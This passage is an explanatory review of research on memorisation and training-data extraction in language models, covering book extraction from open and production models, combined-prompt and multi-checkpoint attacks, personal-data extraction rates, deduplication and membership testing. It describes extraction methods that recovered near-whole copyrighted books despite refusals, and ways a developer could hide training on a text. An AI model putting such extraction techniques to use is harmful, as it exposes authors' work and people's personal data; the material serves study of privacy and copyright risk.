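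The study moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability that the model would produce the last 50 tokens (the suffix) given the first 50. *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 windows. A suffix counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to an average of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix.

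The table shows coverage at three stricter thresholds for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors in the lawsuit. Both books were in the training data of all three models.

| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
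| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covers about 96% of *Harry Potter* and nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, but it completes only about 0.6% of random sequences from Books3. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, even for this model, which had the highest coverage on more books than any other model. A model can therefore memorise some novels almost completely and still average only 0.6%.

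Coverage of the same book can also differ greatly between models of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, it was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. The developers of the last two haven't disclosed whether they trained on Books3, so part of the difference may come from the data. But Meta trained all of the Llama models on Books3, and newer versions still typically memorised more than older ones of about the same size.

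Low coverage with short prompts doesn't rule out extensive memorisation. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. For some other books, longer prompts made little difference.

High coverage also doesn't mean that someone could get the book from the model. The measurement takes every prompt from the book itself, so a person would need at least half the book to extract the other half in pieces. A suffix near the 0.1% threshold might take a thousand tries, with nothing to indicate which output was correct. The researchers therefore tested *Harry Potter* separately. They prompted Llama 3.1 70B with a few words from the first line, let it continue with beam search, and then prompted it only with its own output, apart from inserting chapter headings. This produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book, with a similarity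 score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case, and most of the other books they tested gave nothing like it.

### Whole books from production models

Companies that sell access to a model usually train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and may also filter its output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could still extract long passages. In August and September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on thirteen books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily.

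The paper measures extraction as the share of a book's words that the model reproduced, in the right order, in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The paper's detailed results give 92.3% for Claude, without explaining the difference. The longest passage, from Gemini, was 9,070 words.

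The differences among books were as large as in the open-weight models. The table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results for ten of the books.

| Book | Share of the book's words recovered | Words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 46,972 |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 95,512 |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 65,714 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | 76,001 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 70,660 |
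| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 7,396 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 16,501 |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 1,957 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | 1,081 |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | 243 |

The percentages are relative to each book's length, so the 5.6% of *A Game of Thrones* is more than twice as much text as the 10.1% of *The Catcher in the Rye*. Across all four models, most runs recovered no more than 10% of a book, even though the selection favoured books likely to be memorised.

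A low figure here is weak evidence that the model had memorised little. Each main run began at the opening of the book, and in most cases the output was accurate for at least part of the first chapter before it departed from the original. Memorised text from later in the book was unlikely to appear after that. GPT-4.1 produced the first chapter of *Harry Potter* and then refused to continue, so its 4.0% partly reflects the refusal. More intensive experiments that restarted at each chapter recovered more.

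The figures can't be used to rank the four models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and mostly report the most successful run. They make no claim about which model memorised the most. A run with Claude often cost more than $100, which limited the number of books they could test.

The 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 96% for Llama 3.1 70B concern the same novel but measure different things, and the first is much harder to achieve. The Claude figure counts words that the model actually wrote in one long run after a short opening passage. The Llama figure counts characters that the model would produce with a probability of at least 0.1%, given the preceding 50 tokens of the real book.

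### Changing and combining prompts

Extraction also depends on details of the prompt unrelated to the memorised passage. Longer prompts usually help. *Shared Path* (2025) confirmed this, with a few exceptions, for multilingual models given prompts of 35, 85 and 135 tokens. But many deployed systems place other text before the user's words, such as instructions or documents retrieved by a search tool.

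In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested how placing a document before a prefix affects extraction. They gave three open models 50,000 random prefixes from the web portion of the Pile, first alone, then after a related document, and then after an unrelated one. Adding a document lowered the number of extractable sequences more often than it raised it. Most sequences that were extractable from the prefix alone remained so, especially with longer prefixes, and some became extractable only when a document came first. The changes were concentrated among sequences close to the extraction threshold.

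That threshold is very low. Satvaty and colleagues count a 32-token suffix as extractable if the logarithm of its probability is above −16, or about one in nine million. Many of the sequences that switched status would never appear in practice, with or without the retrieved document. Sequences far above the threshold almost never dropped below it, so retrieved documents offer little protection for the text that a model is most likely to leak.

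An attacker can also exploit this sensitivity by trying several prompts and keeping every successful extraction. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) measured the gain on 100,000 random sequences from Pythia's training data, counting a sequence as extracted if any attempt reproduced its 50-token suffix. Combining prompt lengths extracted more sequences than using the longest prompt alone, because some sequences came out with a short prompt but not with a long one. Adding random characters before the prompt occasionally helped too, while removing or masking tokens inside it sharply reduced the extraction rate.

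Combining models increased the extraction rate further. Larger models memorise more overall, but smaller ones retain some passages that larger ones don't. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, also differ in which passages they retain. Prompting several checkpoints extracted more than 1.5 times as many sequences as prompting the best single one. Combining any two of the three variations (prompt length, model size and checkpoint) gave two to three times the rate of the standard set-up. Developers who release a model in several sizes, or update it regularly, may therefore expose more of the training data than a test of any one version would show.

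More and colleagues also tried to extract 2,000 pieces of personal information from the Pile. They gave the model the text leading up to each item and counted a success if the item appeared anywhere in the next 100 tokens. The best single model recovered 22.16% of the items, combining model sizes recovered 30.97%, and combining checkpoints recovered 33.07%. These rates are far higher than the usual rates for 50-token suffixes, but a name or an email address is much shorter and didn't have to appear at a particular position.

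Some of these items might also be guessable from the prompt. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work arguing that cues in the prompt inflate estimates of memorisation. The paper compares ordinary language models, which write one token at a time from left to right, with diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. With the same kind of prompt, the diffusion models leaked substantially less personal information. They reproduced training text more often when they filled in fewer blanks at each step, which is closer to how ordinary models write.

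Combining attempts extracts more training text, but a real attacker, unlike More and colleagues, doesn't have the training data to check which output is correct. Someone who tries ten prompts on five models gets up to fifty different phone numbers for the same person and has to find out by other means whether any of them is real.

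## Which training samples are extracted, and why those?

Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce almost all of *1984* but very little of most other novels. A common explanation for such differences is that models leak outliers. For example, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) write in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* that models memorise outliers and rare subgroups far more than typical samples. Whether this holds for extraction from language models depends on what "outlier" means.

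### Two meanings of "outlier"

A text is an **outlier in score** if the model gives it a much higher probability than a reference model that never trained on it. A text is an **outlier in content** if it is rare or unlike the rest of the training data. The two properties can occur together or separately:

| Text | Outlier in score? | Outlier in content? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised software licence from thousands of web pages | Yes | No |
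| The numbers from 1 to 100 | No | No |
| Memorised random identifier from a single page | Yes | Yes |
| Eccentric poem that occurs once and left no trace in the model | No | Yes |

Extracted text is nearly always an outlier in score, except for predictable text such as number sequences, because a model rarely outputs a long passage unless it gives that passage an abnormally high probability. This is true almost by definition, so it doesn't help predict which texts will leak. It would help to know that extracted texts have rare content, but the strongest known cause of extraction is repetition, and heavily repeated text is common.

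### Repetition and deduplication

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found large amounts of repeated text even in datasets whose creators had tried to remove it. One 61-word passage about wedding design appeared 61,036 times in C4, a cleaned collection of 360 million web documents. Much of the repetition came from computer-generated pages, such as flight advertisements that differed only in dates and place names. News datasets often contained the same story from several websites.

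The researchers deduplicated C4 in two ways. One method removed repeated strings of at least 50 tokens, and the other removed whole documents that closely resembled another. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version and generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to an exact 50-token copy of training text.

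| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplicating the training data reduced copying by a factor of between 6 and 14 without making the models worse at predicting new text. But given the first 32 tokens of a text, models trained on the deduplicated data still copied the continuation more often if the text had duplicates in the original data. Carlini and colleagues suggest that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some duplicates.

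In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that a sequence with ten copies in the training data was generated, on average, about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy. If generation were proportional to frequency, it would have been generated only ten times as often. If the same relation held at every frequency, each doubling of the copies would make a sequence eight times as common in the output. Text that occurs once in the training data is therefore very rare in a model's output, even when the data contain a great deal of such text.

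A million samples from a model trained on the original C4 dataset contained 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from the training data, or 0.14% of all such sequences in it. The same number of samples from a model that Lee and colleagues had trained on C4 with repeated strings removed contained 68,090, or 0.007%.

Repetition also affects the second stage of the GPT-2 attack, which picks memorised text out of the output. Kandpal and colleagues tested three of that attack's scores on generated sequences. The AUC reached 0.90 for sequences with many copies in the training data but was close to chance for those with only one. The true-positive rate is more informative. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the score that used a reference model identified up to 60% of heavily repeated sequences and 10% of those that occurred once, whereas guessing would identify 0.1%. So a minority of single-copy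 sequences could be clearly distinguished, but they came from a select group, since the model had generated every sequence tested.

Deduplicating the training data lowered the AUC of the reference-model score only from 0.88 to 0.87, but lowered that of the zlib score from 0.76 to 0.67. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the few training sequences a deduplicated model still reproduces may be unusual in some way. Rare content might therefore have more influence on which samples are extracted once duplicates are removed.

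### Inserting texts a set number of times

Naturally occurring duplicates are imperfect evidence of how repetition affects memorisation, because frequently repeated text also tends to be formulaic. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) measured a sequence's complexity by how little it shrinks under compression. They found that simpler sequences were easier to memorise and needed fewer repetitions. A model might therefore memorise a standard disclaimer both because it is common and because it is simple.

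Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, separated the effect of repetition from that of the kind of text by controlling the number of copies. They trained open models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, into which they had inserted book passages, biographies, exam questions and other material. They randomly assigned each text to appear up to 256 times or not at all, and removed web documents that already contained it. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups can't come from differences in the kind of text.

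The table gives the AUC for using a simple loss threshold to separate inserted texts from texts of the same type that the researchers left out. All values are for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Type of text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from unpopular books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies from a template | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
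| Exam questions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a single copy in the training data, the best of the four tests scored no higher than 0.58 on any type of text. With 64 copies, the separation between members and non-members was nearly perfect. The type of text made the most difference between these two counts. Sixteen copies were enough to make most biographies recognisable, but many book passages still looked like non-members.

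Memorisation also depends on how much other data the model was trained on. The same number of copies generally produced weaker memorisation in the model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on 100 billion. This is another reason why the 33 occurrences on one web page that were enough for GPT-2 XL can't be used to predict how many another model would need.

A passage generally needed more copies in the training data to be extracted than to measurably change the model's loss on it. With four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a significantly lower loss on it, but verbatim reproduction did not differ until there were 16 copies.

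A book's popularity by itself had little effect on memorisation. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and obscure public-domain books equally often, the smaller models memorised both about equally well, and the larger models memorised the popular books only slightly better. If this holds for still larger models, *Harry Potter* is probably so easy to extract because the training data contain many copies of its text, rather than many discussions of it.

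### Near-duplicates also count

A text that occurs only once in the training data may still have many close variants there. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether such variants help a model memorise the text. They generated 100 artificial sequences of 100 tokens and inserted ten versions of each into a book: the original and nine copies, each with a fixed number of tokens replaced. They further trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books and tested how well its loss, relative to a reference model's, distinguished the originals from similar sequences it had not been trained on.

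| Versions in the training data | AUC for the original |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| Original only | 0.59 |

Replacing four tokens in each version barely weakened memorisation, and versions that differed in about a third of their tokens still contributed to it. Shilov and colleagues call this mosaic memory, because the model combines overlapping fragments from different texts. The experiment measured membership scores after a small amount of extra training, so it doesn't show how many near-duplicates make a text extractable. The team published later results in *Nature Communications* in January 2026. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), near-duplicates with 10%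 of their content changed have 60% to 80% of the effect of exact copies.

Near-duplicates are common in real training data. Of the sequences with exact duplicates in the Pile that Shilov and colleagues examined, almost 30% also had at least one version with no more than four tokens replaced, and 10% had as many of these versions as exact copies. Studies that count only exact copies therefore underestimate how often a model has effectively seen a text. Ordinary deduplication can also miss these versions, because a changed token every few words breaks up the long matching strings it looks for.

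Two pieces of code can share the same logic but little text. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, gave open models the opening lines of functions from their training data. They looked for completions that behaved like the original but shared little of its text, and that a comparable model without the same exposure to the data didn't produce. The models produced such completions for between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions, depending on the model and dataset. This kind of memorisation was associated with the training data containing variants with a similar meaning.

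### When the model sees a sample

A model can also forget texts from early in training. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models with the inserted texts confined to one part of training. If all the copies came in the first quarter, the final model hadn't memorised them. If they came in the last quarter, more of the texts were extractable than when the same number of copies was spread over the whole of training. The researchers therefore recommend that developers put sensitive data early in training.

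Duan and colleagues found that models can retain some sequences they saw only once, early in training. They prompted later checkpoints of Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, another open model, with 32 tokens from each of a set of complex sequences and counted the edits needed to turn the model's continuation into the true one. The models never memorised the vast majority of the sequences. For the rest, the match fluctuated between checkpoints without an overall decline. Some sequences seemed forgotten and then reappeared although the model had not seen them again, and adding random noise to a model's parameters could also bring them back.

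The two results are compatible if the model forgets most sequences but retains a few, because a few retained sequences barely change an average. It is less certain that the retained sequences appeared only once in training. Duan and colleagues used deduplicated data and repeated the analysis without sequences that shared 30 consecutive tokens with another training example. But the two sequences they print are an automatic reply from a chat channel about the Ubuntu operating system and a blog's disclaimer, and slightly different versions of both probably exist elsewhere. Given the findings on mosaic memory, a 30-token filter is weak protection against such versions.

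### Counterfactual memorisation

Measures based on extraction mostly find common text, because repetition makes text easy to extract. To find rare memorised text, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compared models that had trained on a document with models that had not. The **counterfactual memorisation** of a document *x* is

$$\operatorname{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}[M(A(S),x)]-\mathbb{E}_{S'\not\ni x}[M(A(S'),x)]$$

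Here *S* and *S′* are random subsets of the data, with and without *x* respectively. *A*(*S*) is the model trained on *S*, and *M* measures how well a model predicts *x*. Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens in *x* for which the model's top choice is correct. Suppose models predict 90% of the tokens in an unusual bulletin correctly if they trained on it and 30% if they didn't. The bulletin's counterfactual memorisation is then 0.6. For a common licence, the figures might be 95% and 94%, a difference of only 0.01, because the models that didn't train on this copy trained on others.

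Estimating this separately for each document would require an enormous number of models, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models per dataset and used them to estimate it for every document. They trained each model on a random quarter of about two million documents, so about 100 of the models had trained on any given document and 300 had not.

In a news dataset, counterfactual memorisation scores were highest for texts in capital letters, tables, lists and documents that mixed languages. A notice in capitals about job discrimination scored 0.65 and a soup recipe 0.58. Reports of particular events often had intermediate scores, such as 0.28 for one about a suspended student. Articles about stock options that followed a template scored about 0.04. Among the roughly 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39).

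These scores are the best evidence from language models that content outliers matter. But they measure how much one document changes the model's predictions, and a document can have a high score without being extractable. More unusual documents are also not always memorised more. The documents that were hardest to predict had low scores, because even the models trained on them failed to learn them.

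The models were also small, with about 112 million parameters, and went through their data 60 times, although they began to overfit after about five passes. On the news data, 85% of documents never scored above 0.2 during training. Large models that see most documents only once or a few times should memorise less of each one, but the method takes too much compute to apply to them directly. Kandpal and colleagues regard the reference-model score as an approximation that needs less compute, since it uses one reference model instead of the average over models that did not train on the text. This may explain why that score still worked after deduplication.

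### Why memorising rare examples can be useful

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a theoretical reason why a learning algorithm may have to memorise rare examples. His argument concerns classification, in which a model assigns a label to each input. Suppose the task is to label photographs of animals as bird, fish and so on. The birds belong to many species, most of them rare, and some species appear in only one training photograph. The model may be unable to infer the label of such a photograph from the others, in which case it can label the photograph correctly only by memorising it.

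Memorising the label is useful if the species makes up about one in *n* of all photographs, because the model will then probably label other photographs of that species correctly too. If the species is far rarer, the model gains almost nothing. A single photograph isn't enough to tell how rare the species is, so to avoid missing the useful cases, the model has to memorise the useless ones as well. When many rare groups together make up a substantial share of the data (a long tail), ignoring them noticeably increases the error.

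Feldman defines the memorisation of a label by comparing training with and without the example:

$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

The first term is the probability that a model *h* trained on the full dataset *S* gives example *x<sub>i</sub>* its label *y<sub>i</sub>*, and the second is the same probability for a model trained without that example. Zhang and colleagues adapted their definition from this one. Feldman also proved a lower bound on how much error increases when a model doesn't fit examples that occur once. In a numerical example with 50,000 training examples, ten classes and a standard long-tailed distribution, about 17% of the examples occur once, and failing to fit them adds about 7 percentage points to the lowest possible error of about 15%.

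Some of this carries over to text. Predicting the next token is a classification problem with the vocabulary as its labels, and a model may well benefit from memorising an obscure politician's birthplace that it saw only once. But a birthplace is only a few tokens long, whereas extraction usually concerns dozens of consecutive tokens. Feldman's theorem does not imply that a model must memorise a whole paragraph word for word to predict other text well. Lee and colleagues' deduplication experiments suggest that much verbatim memorisation is unnecessary, since removing repeated text from the training data prevented most of the copying without making the models worse at predicting new text. But Feldman's argument is about examples that occur once. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical results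 apply to more typical datasets.

Outside language modelling, the evidence for content outliers is stronger. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, studied classifiers of images and purchase records that did not overfit. The members that were easiest to identify were often far from the centre of their class. Dorseuil and colleagues derived a formula for linear regression. With *n* samples and *p* input variables, training on sample *i* lowers the expected loss on it by approximately

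$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon_i^2\,\bar h_{ii}}{n-p}$$

where *h̄<sub>ii</sub>* measures how unusual the sample's inputs are and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is its distance from the true trend. The two are multiplied, so a sample with unusual inputs that follows the trend exactly is hardly exposed. The effect also shrinks as the dataset grows. The formula doesn't cover text generation, and the low scores of the hardest documents in the study by Zhang and colleagues show that language models can behave differently.

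### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

No single cause accounts for all the text that models reproduce. Prashanth and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, therefore divide it into three categories:

- **Recitation** is the reproduction of text that occurs many times in the training data, such as a licence.
- **Reconstruction** is the reproduction of text that follows a predictable pattern, such as a numbered list. The model can complete the pattern without having stored the particular text.
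- **Recollection** is the reproduction of text that is neither highly duplicated nor predictable.

Only recollection fits the common idea that models leak rare and unusual text. It also matters most for privacy, because confidential information is more likely to be in complex text that occurs once or a few times. Duan and colleagues found that repeated sequences make up most of what a model memorises, so recollection probably accounts for a minority of it. The category's boundary is also uncertain, because a sequence with few exact copies may have many near-duplicates.

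### Can anyone predict what will leak?

A developer who could identify the most exposed samples might delete them and retrain, but Dorseuil and colleagues note that this often exposes samples that were previously safe. An earlier paper by Carlini and others named this the **privacy onion effect**, because removing one layer uncovers the next. Counterfactual memorisation suggests one way this could happen. If two articles report the same obscure event, each has a low score because the other contains much of the same information. If the developer deletes one, the other becomes the model's only source and its score rises. Exposure therefore depends on the rest of the training data as well as on the sample itself.

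Developers can still estimate which samples are most at risk. For classifiers, Dorseuil and colleagues propose a score that uses the last layer of a single trained network. It identified the most exposed samples better than the training loss did. An outsider usually has neither the network's internal values nor the training data.

An outsider can search the web for copies of a text. A licence or a widely pirated novel is a better candidate for extraction than a diary entry on one obscure blog. But the search doesn't reveal how many copies the developer collected, how many survived deduplication, how much other data the model was trained on, or when in training the text appeared. Even Wei and colleagues, who controlled all of these, could not reliably tell book passages with 16 copies from passages that were not in the training data.

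## When does reproducing a text show that the model was trained on it?

Someone who has the training data can check an extracted passage by searching for it. Most developers keep their training data secret, so for deployed models the output itself has to serve as evidence, on the assumption that the model would be very unlikely to produce the passage without training on it. When that assumption is wrong, the result is a false positive. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) therefore use "completion" for the correct continuation of a known text, and "extraction" only if the text has also been shown to be in the training data.

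### Prompts that contain the answer

A model that follows instructions will repeat almost any text on request. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues gave the instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and asked it to repeat them word for word. It succeeded on 70.1% of these entries and on 70.6% of another 3,000 from after the training cutoff. Without the second test, someone could have reported the first result as a 70% extraction rate.

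A prompt can also give away the answer less obviously. A 2024 method by Schwarzschild and colleagues searches for a string of tokens that makes a model output a given sentence, and treats the sentence as memorised if the string is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token string that makes the model assign an average probability of at least 90% per token to a 17-token line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They also found a 22-token string that does the same for a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson. That string contained several words from the remark, including "worst" and "possible scenario". Brunson made the remark during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Meta had trained the model. Because the method also succeeds on text the model can't have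 memorised, it can't show that Llama 2 13B memorised Gretzky's line, though the model may well have done so.

### Short and predictable matches

Repetitive text also causes false positives in models newer than GPT-2. In an informal check, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B readily continues the nonsense phrase "green pizza telescope" once the prompt has repeated it.

Short matches can also mislead, because a fluent model will often produce the same few words as a human author. Cooper and colleagues criticise *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) for counting every run of five or more matching words as extracted text. That study prompts the model with a detailed plot summary of the target passage and discards five-word runs that also occur in the prompt, but the model could still assemble a matching run from shorter pieces of the summary. Without a test on books the model was not trained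 on, nobody can tell how many of the matches arise this way.

### Counting prompts and plausible outputs

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, Zhang and colleagues derive a rough bound on the false-positive rate of extraction. Let 𝒫 be the set of prompts that someone tries, and 𝒰 the set of all plausible outputs of the relevant length. An extraction succeeds if the target text is the model's top output for at least one prompt. Each prompt has only one top output, so the prompts can produce at most |𝒫| different texts. If the model did not train on the target, and the target was equally likely in advance to be any text in 𝒰, then

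$$\text{false-positive rate}\lesssim\frac{|\mathcal P|}{|\mathcal U|}$$

With 100 prompts and ten million plausible outputs, for example, the rate would be at most about one in 100,000.

The bound is useless for the prompt "1 2 3 4", which has essentially one plausible continuation, and for a prompt that asks the model to repeat a random string. But the opening of a news article can continue in an enormous number of ways. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a *New York Times* article about Russian bounties in Afghanistan that ChatGPT had memorised.

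The bound explains why researchers prefer long, unpredictable targets, which increase the number of plausible outputs, and short or unrelated prompts, which limit the opportunities to steer the model towards the target. It also suggests the problem with an automated prompt search. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>99</sup> possible prompts of 22 tokens, but only about 10<sup>30</sup> plausible sentences of 23 tokens if each step has around 20 plausible choices. Although the search tries only a tiny fraction of these prompts, it uses the target sentence to choose them, so counting only the prompts it tries would make the bound look much better than it is.

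The assumption that all plausible outputs are equally likely is unrealistic. A standard disclaimer could be worded in many ways, but a model trained on thousands of other disclaimers is much more likely to produce the conventional wording. Zhang and colleagues call the assumption a simplification and acknowledge that the size of either set is hard to determine in practice. They still expect the false-positive rate to be essentially zero for the long, unusual passages that extraction studies normally target, and note that those studies report no false positives. The bound supports that expectation but doesn't give a rate for any particular passage.

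### Completing text that was removed from the training data

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can complete text absent from its training data. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every training document. For 151,598 documents, the model produced the next 25 tokens exactly. They then deleted these 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them.

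The deletion had removed only exact copies. One surviving sequence, from a genealogy website, contained questions about the origin and coat of arms of the Irish McSweeney family. The website had the same questions about other surnames. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for texts similar to a few randomly chosen surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of training text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with any of the sequences. This removed about 31% of the training data, and the retrained model completed only about 1% of the sequences. Most of the sequences it completed were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case, with either filter, of a model coming up with a distinctive text on its own.

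In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment as one of ten they ran while training a single 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model completed 74.4% of the tested sequences without having seen any of them verbatim. This is well above 40%, but the model had also trained on 210 billion tokens, which may have contained more near-duplicates.

Cooper and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues count sequences as non-members even though near-duplicates remained in the data. They argue that the model had effectively seen these sequences, so completing them is evidence of memorisation. Liu and colleagues also attribute the completions to near-duplicates and predictable patterns, so the two groups disagree less about the facts than this objection suggests. The 40% mainly shows how little an exact-match filter removes. It gives no reason to think that a model would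 produce a long, distinctive passage without training on it or something close to it.

### Why "member" needs a stated tolerance

The McSweeney completion is a false positive if the definition of a member sets the tolerance at zero. If the tolerance is large enough to cover a changed surname, the deleted sequence is still a member because of the pages about other families. A claim that a model was trained on a text is therefore ambiguous until someone states the tolerance.

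A larger tolerance for differences between texts makes a membership claim easier to support but less specific. The owner of the McSweeney page can't establish that the developer copied it by showing only that the training data contained something similar. For a novelist, the difference hardly matters, since a near-copy of a chapter must derive from the novel somehow. Liu and colleagues argue that the definition of membership should fit its purpose, such as privacy or copyright.

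They also show that a dishonest developer can get around any simple measure of overlap. They took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including an excerpt from a newspaper article, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In one version, they gave each token a 50% chance of being replaced with a random one. After a little further training on such copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters completed the original word for word. Randomly changing the case of letters also generally worked, but cutting the text into short chunks and surrounding them with random tokens mostly failed.

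A developer could make a model recite an article by training it on altered copies, and then truthfully report that the training data contain no long run of words from the article. A search that allowed for a few mismatched tokens would still miss the copies, because about half the tokens in each one are wrong. The recitation would still be good evidence that somebody had used the article, since nobody could have made the altered copies without it.

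### Comparing a text with matched controls

To decide how high a probability must be to indicate memorisation, Cooper and colleagues measure how well the model predicts similar text that it can't have memorised. Each such text is a **matched control**, a known non-member chosen to resemble the text under test (the candidate). The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the model, the decoding rule, the way of choosing prompts, the score and the acceptable false-positive rate before looking at any results. The score might be the probability of a 50-token suffix given the 50 tokens before it.
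2. Collect *N* controls in the same way as the candidates, with the same source, format and length. For a Wikipedia entry, these could be entries from after the training cutoff.
3. Score the candidate and all the controls with exactly the same procedure.
4. Work out how many of the controls score at least as high as the candidate.

The last step gives the **conformal *p*-value** of a candidate *s*:

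$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\text{number of controls with a score of at least score}(s)}{N+1}$$

If two of 5,000 controls score at least as high as the candidate, the *p*-value is 3/5,001, or about 0.06%. This is below the researcher's acceptable false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the researcher concludes that the model memorised the candidate.

The same rule can be written as a threshold. For an acceptable rate α, let *K* be α(*N* + 1), rounded down. A candidate must score strictly above the *K*-th highest control score. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, *K* is 5, so the candidate must score above the fifth-highest control.

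If the candidate is a non-member drawn in the same way as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the *N* + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the top *K* is therefore *K*/(*N* + 1), which in the example is 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. This guarantee requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, and ties can only lower the chance of a false positive.

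Setting the threshold from the controls' scores also removes the need for a separate rule against prompts that give away the answer. If the model repeats any text on request, the controls score as high as the candidates, so the threshold rises and no candidate passes.

The guarantee has several limits:

- **Number of controls:** with 5,000 controls, the lowest rate that the test can guarantee is 1/5,001, or 0.02%. A lower rate requires more controls.
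- **Choice of controls:** the 0.1% is an average over all the sets of controls that the researcher might have drawn. For 95% of such sets, the true rate lies between about 0.03% and 0.2%.
- **Number of candidates:** the rate applies to each candidate separately. Someone who tests 5,000 non-members at 0.1% should expect about five false positives.
- **Candidates that fail:** a score below the threshold, like a failed extraction, doesn't show that the text was a non-member.

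The false-positive rate also applies to non-members in general, not to a single text. Measuring the single-text rate of Zhang and colleagues would require retraining the developer's model without that text.

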